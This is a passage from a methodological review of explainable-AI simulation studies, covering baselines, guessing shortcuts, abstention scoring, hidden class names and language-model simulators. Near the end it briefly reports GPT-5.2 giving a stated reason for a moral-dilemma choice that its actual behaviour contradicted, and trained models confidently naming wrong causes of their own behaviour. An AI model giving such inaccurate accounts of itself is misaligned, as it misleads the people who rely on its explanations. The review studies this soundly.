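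The phases weren't independent, since the same questions appeared in both. If each participant also answered the same questions twice, McNemar's test would be fairer. A net gain of seven would then be significant only if no more than nine of the 350 answers had switched between right and wrong. If 35 had switched, or one in ten, 21 would have gone from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, and chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time.

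The data are consistent with a useful gain, no gain or a small loss, so they don't justify the claim in Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations "yield measurable accuracy gains" for people. Hong and Roth are more careful elsewhere, where they call the improvements modest and uneven and acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect small effects.

The rise in confidence is far too large to be due to chance, but it isn't evidence of understanding. In the second phase, participants rated themselves between "confident" and "very confident" on average, yet they were wrong more than a third of the time. Hong and Roth describe people who abandoned a correct first prediction because of a persuasive detail. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and the participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. The study had no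 placebo group, so some of the confidence may have come simply from having more to read.

A few more figures would settle most of this. The most useful would be the number of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, with a record of who gave each answer to which question. Splitting accuracy by whether GPT-4 changed its answer would also let readers check whether people just repeated the first answer more often. Hong and Roth plan to release the annotations, so others could calculate all of these figures. But estimating what participants would have scored on a second attempt without explanations would take a new group of people.

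### A task that people can barely do

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), participants predicted whether a model would call a hotel review genuine or fake. It was hard to score well by guessing the true label, because people judge such reviews correctly only about 60% of the time. Of the two models, a simple weighted sum of words was right 87.8% of the time, and one based on BERT, a neural language model, was right 89.8% of the time.

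If people's errors are independent of the model's, someone with that level of skill who always answers with their own guess at the true label would match the BERT-based model on 58% of reviews. On a task that people get right 90% of the time, the same strategy would match the model on 82% of items. Arora and colleagues therefore had little need to balance the items by model correctness. Half the reviews were genuine and half were fake, so always giving the same answer would also have scored close to 50%.

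Explanations could still have raised scores by making people better at spotting fake reviews, since each extra point of skill at that task adds 0.8 points to the match rate. But participants received feedback on the model's outputs, not on which reviews were really fake, so anything they learned about spotting fakes would have come from the model and could fairly be counted as knowledge of it.

The study had 173 participants in seven groups of about 25, and two of the groups saw no explanations. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews, so nobody had to remember a long training phase. For each review, participants first predicted the model's output. They then had up to three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in its output, without changing what the review said about the stay. The model's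 confidence updated as they typed. Explanations appeared only in training, and only after the prediction.

These results are for the BERT model. Integrated gradients scores each word by adding up the model's sensitivity to it along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The last two kinds of explanation come from a simple word-weighting model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT.

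| Explanation in training | Simulation accuracy | Test reviews whose output flipped | Drop in confidence on test reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Word weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same, with 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved prediction. People without explanations scored 57.1%, almost exactly what someone with ordinary skill at spotting fakes would get by naming the true label. Arora and colleagues call this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because participants could also test the model on their own inputs, an average of about 225 each. The intervals are narrower than in many studies but don't rule out a useful effect. The estimated gain from the imitation's word weights was 3.4 points, with an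 interval from −2.0 to +8.8.

Two features of the design make a gain harder to find. First, Arora and colleagues calculated simulation accuracy over training and test reviews together, so it includes predictions that people made after seeing few or no explanations. If an explanation's benefit grew steadily from zero to six points over the session, the average benefit would be about three points. Second, the task was hard. Everybody scored between 53% and 61%, which could mean that people learned nothing from the explanations, or that 20 reviews are too few to learn such a subtle model.

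The editing task distinguished the explanations much better. Showing participants 20 cue words for each class raised the share of flipped test reviews by an estimated 18.7 percentage points (interval 10.8 to 26.6). Participants could no longer see the list during the test, but about 18% of their insertions contained words from it. Guessing strategies help little in this task because participants don't have to name a label. Trial and error does help, but the group without explanations could use it too.

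The people with cue words were the best at changing the model's output but no better than anyone else at predicting it. Arora and colleagues suggest that someone may learn a few of the model's associations without knowing how they combine. A person can lower the model's confidence by knowing one word that shifts it in the right direction, but predicting the output requires weighing all the words that shift it either way.

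The editing result for the word-weighting model is less secure than the paper suggests. The paper reports that explanations significantly increased the drop in confidence on test reviews, by about three points, but the interval in its table is −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

### Hidden labels and visible explanations

Another way to stop people naming the true label is to hide the class names. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways to explain image classifiers in 19 studies with 950 participants in total. In one task, participants saw a photograph with four explanations, each for a different unnamed class, and picked the class they thought the model had predicted. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Most of the photographs showed birds whose species few people could have named anyway.

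With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, participants picked the model's output 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. The second figure is more informative because someone who just looks for the most sensible explanation will tend to pick the true class. With BagNet, a model that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, the figures were 50.4% and 30.0%. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap shows the most evidence, so anyone who could find the reddest map would know the model's output. People often couldn't find it because the maps for the top classes looked alike.

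This test fails the fifth question on the checklist because people see the explanations alongside the items they have to predict. It therefore measures whether people can read an explanation, not whether they can predict the model without one.

Kim and colleagues compared their results with chance instead of a group without explanations. With the class names hidden, they argue, such a group would have had no relevant information. That is right when there are four options to choose from. It is less convincing for their other main task, in which participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought it was correct:

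| Explanation, bird photographs | Believed when the model was right | Believed when it was wrong | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 51.6% |

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explain a prediction by matching parts of the picture to stored patches of training images. With all four methods, people believed most of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people believe a model's predictions, whether or not they are correct. But people may believe most predictions by default, as the participants in Yang and colleagues' picture study seemed to. A group who saw the photograph without an explanation would have measured this default. Without such a group, the table can't show that the explanations caused the belief, only that they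 did little to expose errors.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, also hid the class names. They asked 340 people to predict whether a neural network would classify wines and mushrooms as "Type 1" or "Type 2". Half of the outputs were of each type. Some participants saw a decision tree that approximated the network, others a list of weights, and others a mixture. Each person made 40 predictions with feedback, some with the explanation in view and some without.

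People were right about 78.7% of the mushrooms with the decision tree in view and 63.9% with it hidden. For the wines, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Everybody saw explanations on other trials, so the lower figures reflect what people could remember of a tree, not what they would have scored if they had never seen one. The differences of about 15 and 11 points therefore don't measure the gain from explanations. For the weights, accuracy with and without the explanation in view did not differ significantly. That could mean that people had memorised the weights, as Rawshan and colleagues suggest, or that the weights never helped much. Telling these apart would require a group that saw no explanations.

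Rawshan and colleagues chose the items so that each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of them, so someone who followed an explanation perfectly would score 90%. The score of 78.7% with the tree is therefore 72% of the way from guessing (50%) to perfect use of the explanation. On mushrooms, people using the weights scored 65.6%, which is 39% of the way.

In a second session, participants had to change one feature of an item so that the network's output changed. On the wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. The paper reports no score for a simple strategy such as pushing the strongest feature to the end of its range, although participants were told to make the smallest change that would work. People with trees made more cautious changes. In the researchers' simulation of such users, bigger changes succeeded more often, so part of the advantage of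 weights may have come from people making bigger changes with them.

### Two recent studies with stronger comparisons, and one with a weaker one

The preregistered study in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* is among the best controlled of recent years. Its 200 participants predicted the class of a curve from a heatmap that covered all or part of the curve's decisive section. They scored 69.0% when the heatmap covered the whole section, 62.5% when it covered 85%, 54.4% when it covered 70% and 52.5% when it covered 55%. Participants could see the heatmap during the test, but it showed only where to look, so it couldn't reveal the class.

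The researchers decided in advance that a difference of less than ten points would not matter, and they tested whether each difference was smaller than that as well as whether it differed from zero. This let them conclude that lowering coverage from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, while the 6.6-point drop from full coverage to 85% remained inconclusive. Most small studies can't distinguish a negligible difference from an inconclusive result. There was no group without heatmaps, so the 16.5-point gap between the best and worst heatmaps shows only the benefit of an accurate explanation over a poor one. Even with fully accurate heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people stated the rule by naming the peaks and valleys that defined the classes.

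*CoAX* did have a group that never saw explanations, and it tested people both with and without explanations in view. The difference between the two tests shows why the fifth question matters. When participants could see bars that counted for and against each class, their answers fitted a strategy of adding up the bars. Without the bars, only 32% to 65% still fitted it, depending on the dataset. The others seemed to rely on a few features they considered important, like the people who had never seen an explanation.

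*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* fails on the first question. The researchers chose 20 texts from each dataset so that every model they tested was right on 80% to 90% of them. A participant who ignored the explanations and labelled each text correctly would have predicted the model's label for 80% to 90% of them.

### Prediction as a proxy for decisions

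A study could pass all six checks and still measure the wrong thing. People use a model to make better decisions, and rarely to predict what it will do. An explanation that helps with one task may not help with the other.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with a decision task, using the same 24 pictures of meals in both. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the prediction experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In the decision experiment, 102 other people judged the meals themselves, most of them while seeing the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

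| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding when the AI was right: accuracy | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding when the AI was wrong: accuracy | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task showed no difference between the explanations. In the decision task, people were much better at overruling a wrong AI when they saw similar meals (p = .01). Most people in the prediction experiment preferred the AI that showed similar meals, while most people in the decision experiment preferred the one that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

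They think the reason is attention, because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. When they asked 11 other people to think aloud while making decisions, 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction experiment. Talking may have made them pay attention to explanations they would otherwise have skimmed, though 11 people is a very small sample.

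However, the prediction task in this comparison was poor. Participants saw the true fat content of every meal, so they could have scored 75% by always naming the true label, 11 points more than they achieved. When the AI's explanation was wrong, their predictions were right only 40% or 41% of the time. The experiment shows that a badly controlled prediction task can miss a difference that matters for decisions, but it doesn't show whether a balanced task would have found it.

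Decision tasks need the same scrutiny. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw an AI's recommendations with explanations averaged 74%, and people who saw recommendations alone averaged 68%. They report this difference as significant (p = .02), but the degrees of freedom show that they treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. Explanations raised the average only to about the 75% that people would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

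Researchers who use prediction tasks have since defended them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* accepts that success at prediction may not carry over to decisions but calls prediction a "minimal requirement". It argues that if explanations can't help people predict a model under controlled conditions, they are unlikely to improve decisions. *CoAX* similarly treats understanding a model's predictions as a prerequisite for working well with it.

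This is too strong as a general rule. Someone making a decision usually has the AI's answer already and only has to judge whether to accept it. If the list of ingredients includes avocado but the plate holds apples, the user can reject the answer without being able to predict the next one. The similar meals helped people reject wrong answers but didn't help them predict the model. Arora and colleagues' cue words likewise helped people change a model's output but not predict it.

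People who can predict a model may still be unable to correct its mistakes. Arora and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with models that estimate house prices, in which people could predict a model with two features but couldn't correct its mistakes.

A simulation test is still the right test when people have to predict what a model will do, for example when deciding which cases to hand over to it. It also tests the common claim that an explanation helps people understand how a model behaves. A researcher who claims that an explanation improves decisions should test decisions, with one group that gets no AI and another that gets recommendations without explanations, as Buçinca and colleagues did.

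### Do better controls go with smaller gains?

The table lists these studies alongside those by Hase and Bansal and by Colin and colleagues. "Best simple guess" is the highest score from any guessing strategy that a reader can work out from the paper.

| Study | Best simple guess | Comparison without explanations | Explanations in view during the test | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
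| Hase and Bansal, forward test | 50% | Same people, earlier | No | −2.6 to +5.7 |
| Hase and Bansal, counterfactual test | About 50% | Same people, earlier | Yes, for the original input | +2.5 to +9.5 |
| Colin and colleagues, Grad-CAM | 50% for huskies and foxes | Separate group | No | +20.9 for huskies, −6.3 for foxes |
| Arora and colleagues | About 58% | Separate group | No | −1.7 to +3.4 |
| Hong and Roth | 54% on the full set, unknown for the items used | Same questions, earlier | Yes, for the first question | +2.0 |
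| *CoAX* | Not clear | Separate small group | Both ways | Significant gains, varying by dataset |
| *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* | 50% | None | Yes | +16.5, best against worst heatmap |
| Rawshan and colleagues, trees | 50% | None | Both ways | +10.9 and +14.8, in view against hidden |
| Kim and colleagues, Grad-CAM on birds | 25% | None, chance only | Yes | +28.6 above chance when the model was wrong |
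| Buçinca and colleagues, prediction | 75% | None | Yes | 0 between two explanations |

Studies with better controls seem to find smaller gains, but this pattern is weak evidence of how much a baseline would shrink a gain. Most of the studies that kept explanations out of the test and compared people with a proper baseline found changes of a few points either way. Most of the larger differences come from studies without such a baseline, but those differences measure other effects. For example, people unsurprisingly do better with a decision tree in view than from memory.

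Stronger controls did not always go with smaller gains. Colin and colleagues' husky experiment used balanced items, a separate comparison group and test items shown without explanations, and it found one of the largest gains in the table. Hong and Roth had weaker controls and found a gain of only two points. A heatmap shows at a glance what the husky classifier relied on, so the kind of model may affect the gain more than the controls do.

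In theory, better controls can raise the measured gain from explanations as well as lower it. They remove credit for guessing, but they can also reveal learning that an ordinary test hides, as happened when Yang and colleagues used a set of pictures that the model often got wrong.

Ten rows can't show whether controls affect the size of the gain. Even if all the rows came from independent studies and measured the same kind of gain, a correlation between the number of controls and the size of the gain would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant. The studies also differ in their models, explanations, participants and tasks, and any of these differences could create or hide a correlation. A direct test would use one model and one kind of explanation, and randomly assign people to a controlled or an uncontrolled version of the same experiment, each including a group that sees no explanations.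 It would need a large sample, because the difference between two independent gains has twice the variance of either one.

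## Using language models in place of participants

People are the most expensive part of a simulation test, so some researchers ask a language model to make the predictions instead. This simulator receives the examples and explanations in a prompt, then predicts the explained model's outputs for new inputs. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 24,560 combinations of dataset, model, explanation and prompt for about $7. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one extra method on people costs about $50.

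*ConSim* offers simulators as a cheap approximation that could show which human studies are worth paying for, not as a replacement for people. It cites work by De Bona and colleagues in which simulator results tended to correlate with human results. Later studies give reasons to doubt that this correlation holds in general.

### Which controls carry over

The baseline is easier to measure with a language model than with people. The language model retains nothing from one prompt to the next, so researchers can give it the same test with and without explanations, and neither practice nor fatigue affects the second score.

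Forced prediction also works almost every time with language models. When Poché and colleagues extended the *ConSim* work in September 2026, their simulators gave a usable class name more than 99% of the time. The researchers excluded the remaining answers from the score instead of counting them as wrong. This is harmless at such a low rate, but if unusable answers were common, a simulator could score higher by giving them on hard items.

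A study that uses language models as simulators has no good equivalent of the number of participants. Poché and colleagues drew 50 samples of 20 test items for each set of classes, so their averages are precise for each simulator. But a simulator that answers 1,000 items still counts as only one reader. The study used four simulators, and three of them gave the same prediction about 85% of the time, so the results are weak evidence of how much human readers would differ.

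### Balanced items that simulators could already predict

Poché and colleagues balanced their items by whether the classifier was correct. They tested three kinds of explanation for text classifiers: word weights such as LIME's, written rationales, and concepts, which are short lists of words describing patterns inside the classifier. They also gave the simulators prompts with only the task description and class names, and no examples of the classifier's outputs.

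Even with those bare prompts, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, a simulator had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matched all of its correct outputs (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70). The simulators had no information about this particular classifier, so they must have made many of the same mistakes on their own. For a dataset of short biographies, the researchers picked groups of jobs that the classifier often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon, and a language model may well confuse the same texts. Doubtful labels would also make the simulators' errors overlap with the classifier's.

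On IMDB film reviews, the balancing worked as intended. The simulators' predictions matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, while those from the bare prompts matched the true labels more than 90% of the time. Even when given explanations, the simulators were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output.

Across all datasets, concept explanations generally raised scores by one to three points for three of the four simulators. Word weights significantly helped only one simulator, and rationales helped none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most explanations than with the same examples alone.

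Poché and colleagues point out that these gains may be small because the explanations contain little useful information, or because the simulators fail to use the information that is there. One comparison suggests the second cause. For the class "dentist", one method showed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence in favour, while another showed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against. Simulators scored 71.2% with either method on the group of jobs that includes dentist.

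Telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores. A better check would be to build a classifier with a known quirk, such as labeling as negative every review that mentions a sequel, and to write an explanation that states the quirk. If a simulator still gives those reviews their true labels, it isn't using explanations, and its scores can't show whether one explanation is better than another.

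### Hidden class names

If simulators rely on the meaning of the class names, researchers can replace a name like "surgeon" with "Class 0", so that the simulator has to work out what each class is from the examples and explanations. Kim et al. and Rawshan et al. hid the names from human participants for the same reason.

Poché and colleagues found that this creates a second shortcut. They invented an explanation called "classes-as-concepts", which only names the class. For example, when the classifier outputs Class 0, the explanation lists the concept "surgeon". This gives no information about how the classifier works, but it identifies Class 0 as "surgeon", so the simulator can go back to sorting the texts by itself.

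With the names hidden, classes-as-concepts, which is just a list of class names, scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation. The best real concept method scored about 11.6 points higher than no explanation, 2.2 points less than the list. With the names visible, classes-as-concepts differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points.

Removing class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because "scalpel" and "operating theatre" identify a surgeon just as well. A human study that hides class names should therefore include a group that gets a plain key to the classes and no explanations. If participants given real explanations don't predict the model better than this group, they may have learned only what the classes were.

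Besides such a label-leaking baseline, Poché and colleagues recommend oversampling the classifier's errors, choosing new or difficult tasks, and using enough samples for stable estimates. They found that explanations helped most clearly with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did worse without them. They also recommend using several simulators, reporting their results separately, and favouring better language models. However, a simulator used to pilot a human study should make the same mistakes as participants, which the most capable model may not do.

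The study's simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Their training data also probably included the tested tasks. Larger models, or models that reason first, might make better use of explanations.

### Simulators that may decline to answer

Hong and Roth gave their follow-up questions to people and to two language models as simulators. Explanations helped GPT-3.5, the weaker model, gain about 31 points on average and GPT-4.1, the stronger one, gain about 15, while human participants gained two.

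Much of this difference comes from the scoring. People had to answer every question, but the simulators could abstain, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong. One sign of this is that the weaker simulator's baseline on questions with added facts was 40.5%, below the 50% that random guessing would average on yes/no questions.

The table shows one typical case, in which GPT-4 wrote both the step-by-step explanations and the follow-up questions. In the last row for each simulator, every question it declined to answer gets half credit.

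| Simulator | Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Questions answered | 56.6% | 91.4% | +34.8 |
| | Right when it answered | 84.3% | 88.2% | +3.9 |
| | Published accuracy | 47.6% | 80.7% | +33.1 |
| | Accuracy with coin flips | 69.3% | 85.0% | +15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Questions answered | 76.8% | 91.9% | +15.1 |
| | Right when it answered | 86.0% | 88.1% | +2.1 |
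| | Published accuracy | 66.0% | 80.9% | +14.9 |
| | Accuracy with coin flips | 77.6% | 85.0% | +7.4 |

Replacing declined answers with coin flips would reduce the average gain over all 42 combinations of explanation and question type to about 15 points for the weaker simulator and 8 for the stronger. These figures are approximate because a few rows in the published tables are internally inconsistent. If the simulators would have been as accurate on the questions they declined as on those they answered, explanations would have added only two or three points, about as much as they did for people. Finding out which estimate is closer would require rerunning the simulators and making them answer every question.

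Hong and Roth also report that explanations made simulators less likely to repeat GPT-4's first answer. The drop was largest, at 20 to 30 points, for follow-up questions written by language models when the first answer was wrong. They treat repetition in these cases as clearly undesirable. But the simulator's task was to predict GPT-4, which may well make the same mistake twice, so we can't tell whether a simulator was right to abandon the first answer without knowing whether GPT-4 abandoned it too.

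### Do simulators predict as people do?

On the questions that participants had also answered, the weaker simulator made the same prediction as they did about 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. The stronger simulator matched them about 57% of the time in both phases, based on an average of Hong and Roth's figures for the seven question types.

This is hardly more than we would expect from predictors whose mistakes are unrelated. Participants were right 61.4% of the time without explanations. If a simulator were right 75% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, their expected agreement under the match-rate formula for balanced items would be 0.614 × 0.75 + 0.386 × 0.25, or 56%.

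Agreement also varied with the kind of question. Without explanations, the weaker simulator and the participants agreed on 74% to 78% of the questions that added facts, replaced a key term or moved along a scale. On these questions, both could have agreed by repeating GPT-4's first answer. When the question reversed an assumption, they agreed only 35% of the time, and explanations lowered this to 30%. A researcher who piloted the reversed-assumption questions on the simulator would have learned little about what people find hard.

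Results can vary just as much between simulators. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026), quoting the sentence that most influenced Llama's answer raised exact matches by 16.9 points with GPT-5 mini as the simulator, but by only 3.9 points with DeepSeek-R1. Step-by-step reasoning was the most helpful explanation for both, adding 24.0 points with GPT-5 mini and 17.9 with DeepSeek-R1.

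### Swapping one model's reasoning for another's

The simulator may have made those large gains from step-by-step reasoning without learning about the model. Its task was to predict a model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The published prompts gave the simulator both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage, so any explanation that quoted the passage also helped it find the correct answer. Even a randomly chosen sentence, presented as the model's evidence, raised exact matches for Llama by 4.5 points.

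To measure this kind of help, Hong and Roth gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. With Llama's reasoning, the gain was 24.0 points for predicting Llama and averaged 18.2 for predicting the other two models. That comparison changes the model to be predicted as well as the source of the reasoning, and some models may be easier to predict than others. It is fairer to keep the predicted model the same:

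| Model to predict | Gain from its own reasoning | Average gain from the other two models' reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 20.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen | 22.3 | 21.0 | 1.3 |
| Average | 21.5 | 19.6 | 2.0 |

About nine tenths of the benefit remained when the reasoning came from the wrong model. The model's own reasoning helped slightly more in all six pairings, but with 1,204 questions the margin of error on such a difference could be as much as four points.

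The swap would be just as useful with people. A placebo controls only for having something to read, whereas an explanation from another model also controls for the facts and hints that help people solve the task themselves. For the film reviews, the procedure would be:

1. Train a second classifier that reaches similar accuracy in a different way.
2. Choose learning examples on which both classifiers give the same output, so that neither set of explanations contradicts the outputs shown.
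3. Explain the examples for both classifiers with the same method.
4. Randomly assign participants to see the first classifier's explanations, the second's, or none.
5. Ask everyone to predict the first classifier.

Suppose one group sees explanations of the classifier it has to predict and scores 71%, a second sees explanations of the wrong classifier and scores 68%, and a third sees no explanations and scores 60%. A conventional study would report a gain of 11 points, but explanations of the wrong classifier also produce 8 of them. The other 3 points are what people learned specifically about the classifier they had to predict.

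The main objection is that two classifiers trained on the same reviews will share many habits. If both ignore sarcasm, people can learn this from either set of explanations, so the swap will subtract real knowledge of the classifier along with help on the task. The 3 points are therefore a cautious estimate, and the group without explanations is still necessary. Including test reviews on which the classifiers disagree makes the comparison more sensitive, because participants who learned about the other classifier will mispredict those.

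Mayne and colleagues ran a matched version of the swap, in which the other model had behaved the same way on the question. A model's own explanations still helped simulators more than the other model's did, even when the other model was stronger. So explanations can contain some information specific to the model that wrote them, at least when it classifies patients or employees from short descriptions.

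### Weak and strong readers

How much an explanation helps can also depend on how capable the simulator is. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

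They turned experiments like this into claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were plausible because an AI agent investigating the behaviour had chosen to test them. About half of the claims were true, so a simulator couldn't do well by always predicting no change.

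Five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims with and without the model's own explanation of its behavior. The explanations did not help, whether they came from a small model or a large one. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the models on the results of earlier investigations to improve their explanations. The new explanations helped the weak simulators but hurt the strong ones, which had predicted well from the conversation alone. The trained models confidently named specific causes but were often wrong.

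A researcher who tested these explanations only on a weak simulator would have concluded that the training worked. Human participants might resemble either weak or strong simulators, and a software engineer and a newcomer to programming might react to the same explanation in opposite ways.

Mayne and colleagues found gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points from models' explanations, averaged over five simulators. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because Mayne and colleagues used short, structured records instead of long conversations. The uneven mix of changed and unchanged answers in the earlier study may also have enlarged its gains.

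### Piloting a human study

A pilot with language models is most useful for choosing test items. The designer gives several language models the task description and the candidate items, without examples or explanations, and records which items most of them predict correctly. Removing all of these items would reward participants for rejecting the most sensible answer, as Hase and Potts's selection could, so it is better to take equal numbers of items that the language models can and can't predict from each of the four cells. A 32-item test would then have four of each in every cell.

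The simulators that helped select the items will score about 50% on them by construction, so the designer needs different simulators for any further tests. The designer can use these to try the classes-as-concepts baseline and the swap before paying for the extra groups of participants, and to find explanations that need checking. Mayne and colleagues found that all five of their simulators predicted wrongly after seeing about 6% to 15% of explanations. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it swerved. The explanation would probably mislead people too, and the designer may want to know how many such items the test contains.

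A pilot of this kind can't provide an estimate of how much people will gain, because simulators don't get tired, forget the examples or skim a long explanation, and their errors don't closely follow those of human participants. For the same reason, an explanation that doesn't help simulators might still help people, so that result alone isn't enough to reject it. To choose a sample size, the designer also needs to know how much people differ from one another. Repeated runs of a few language models can't show this, so the designer still has to test a small group of people.
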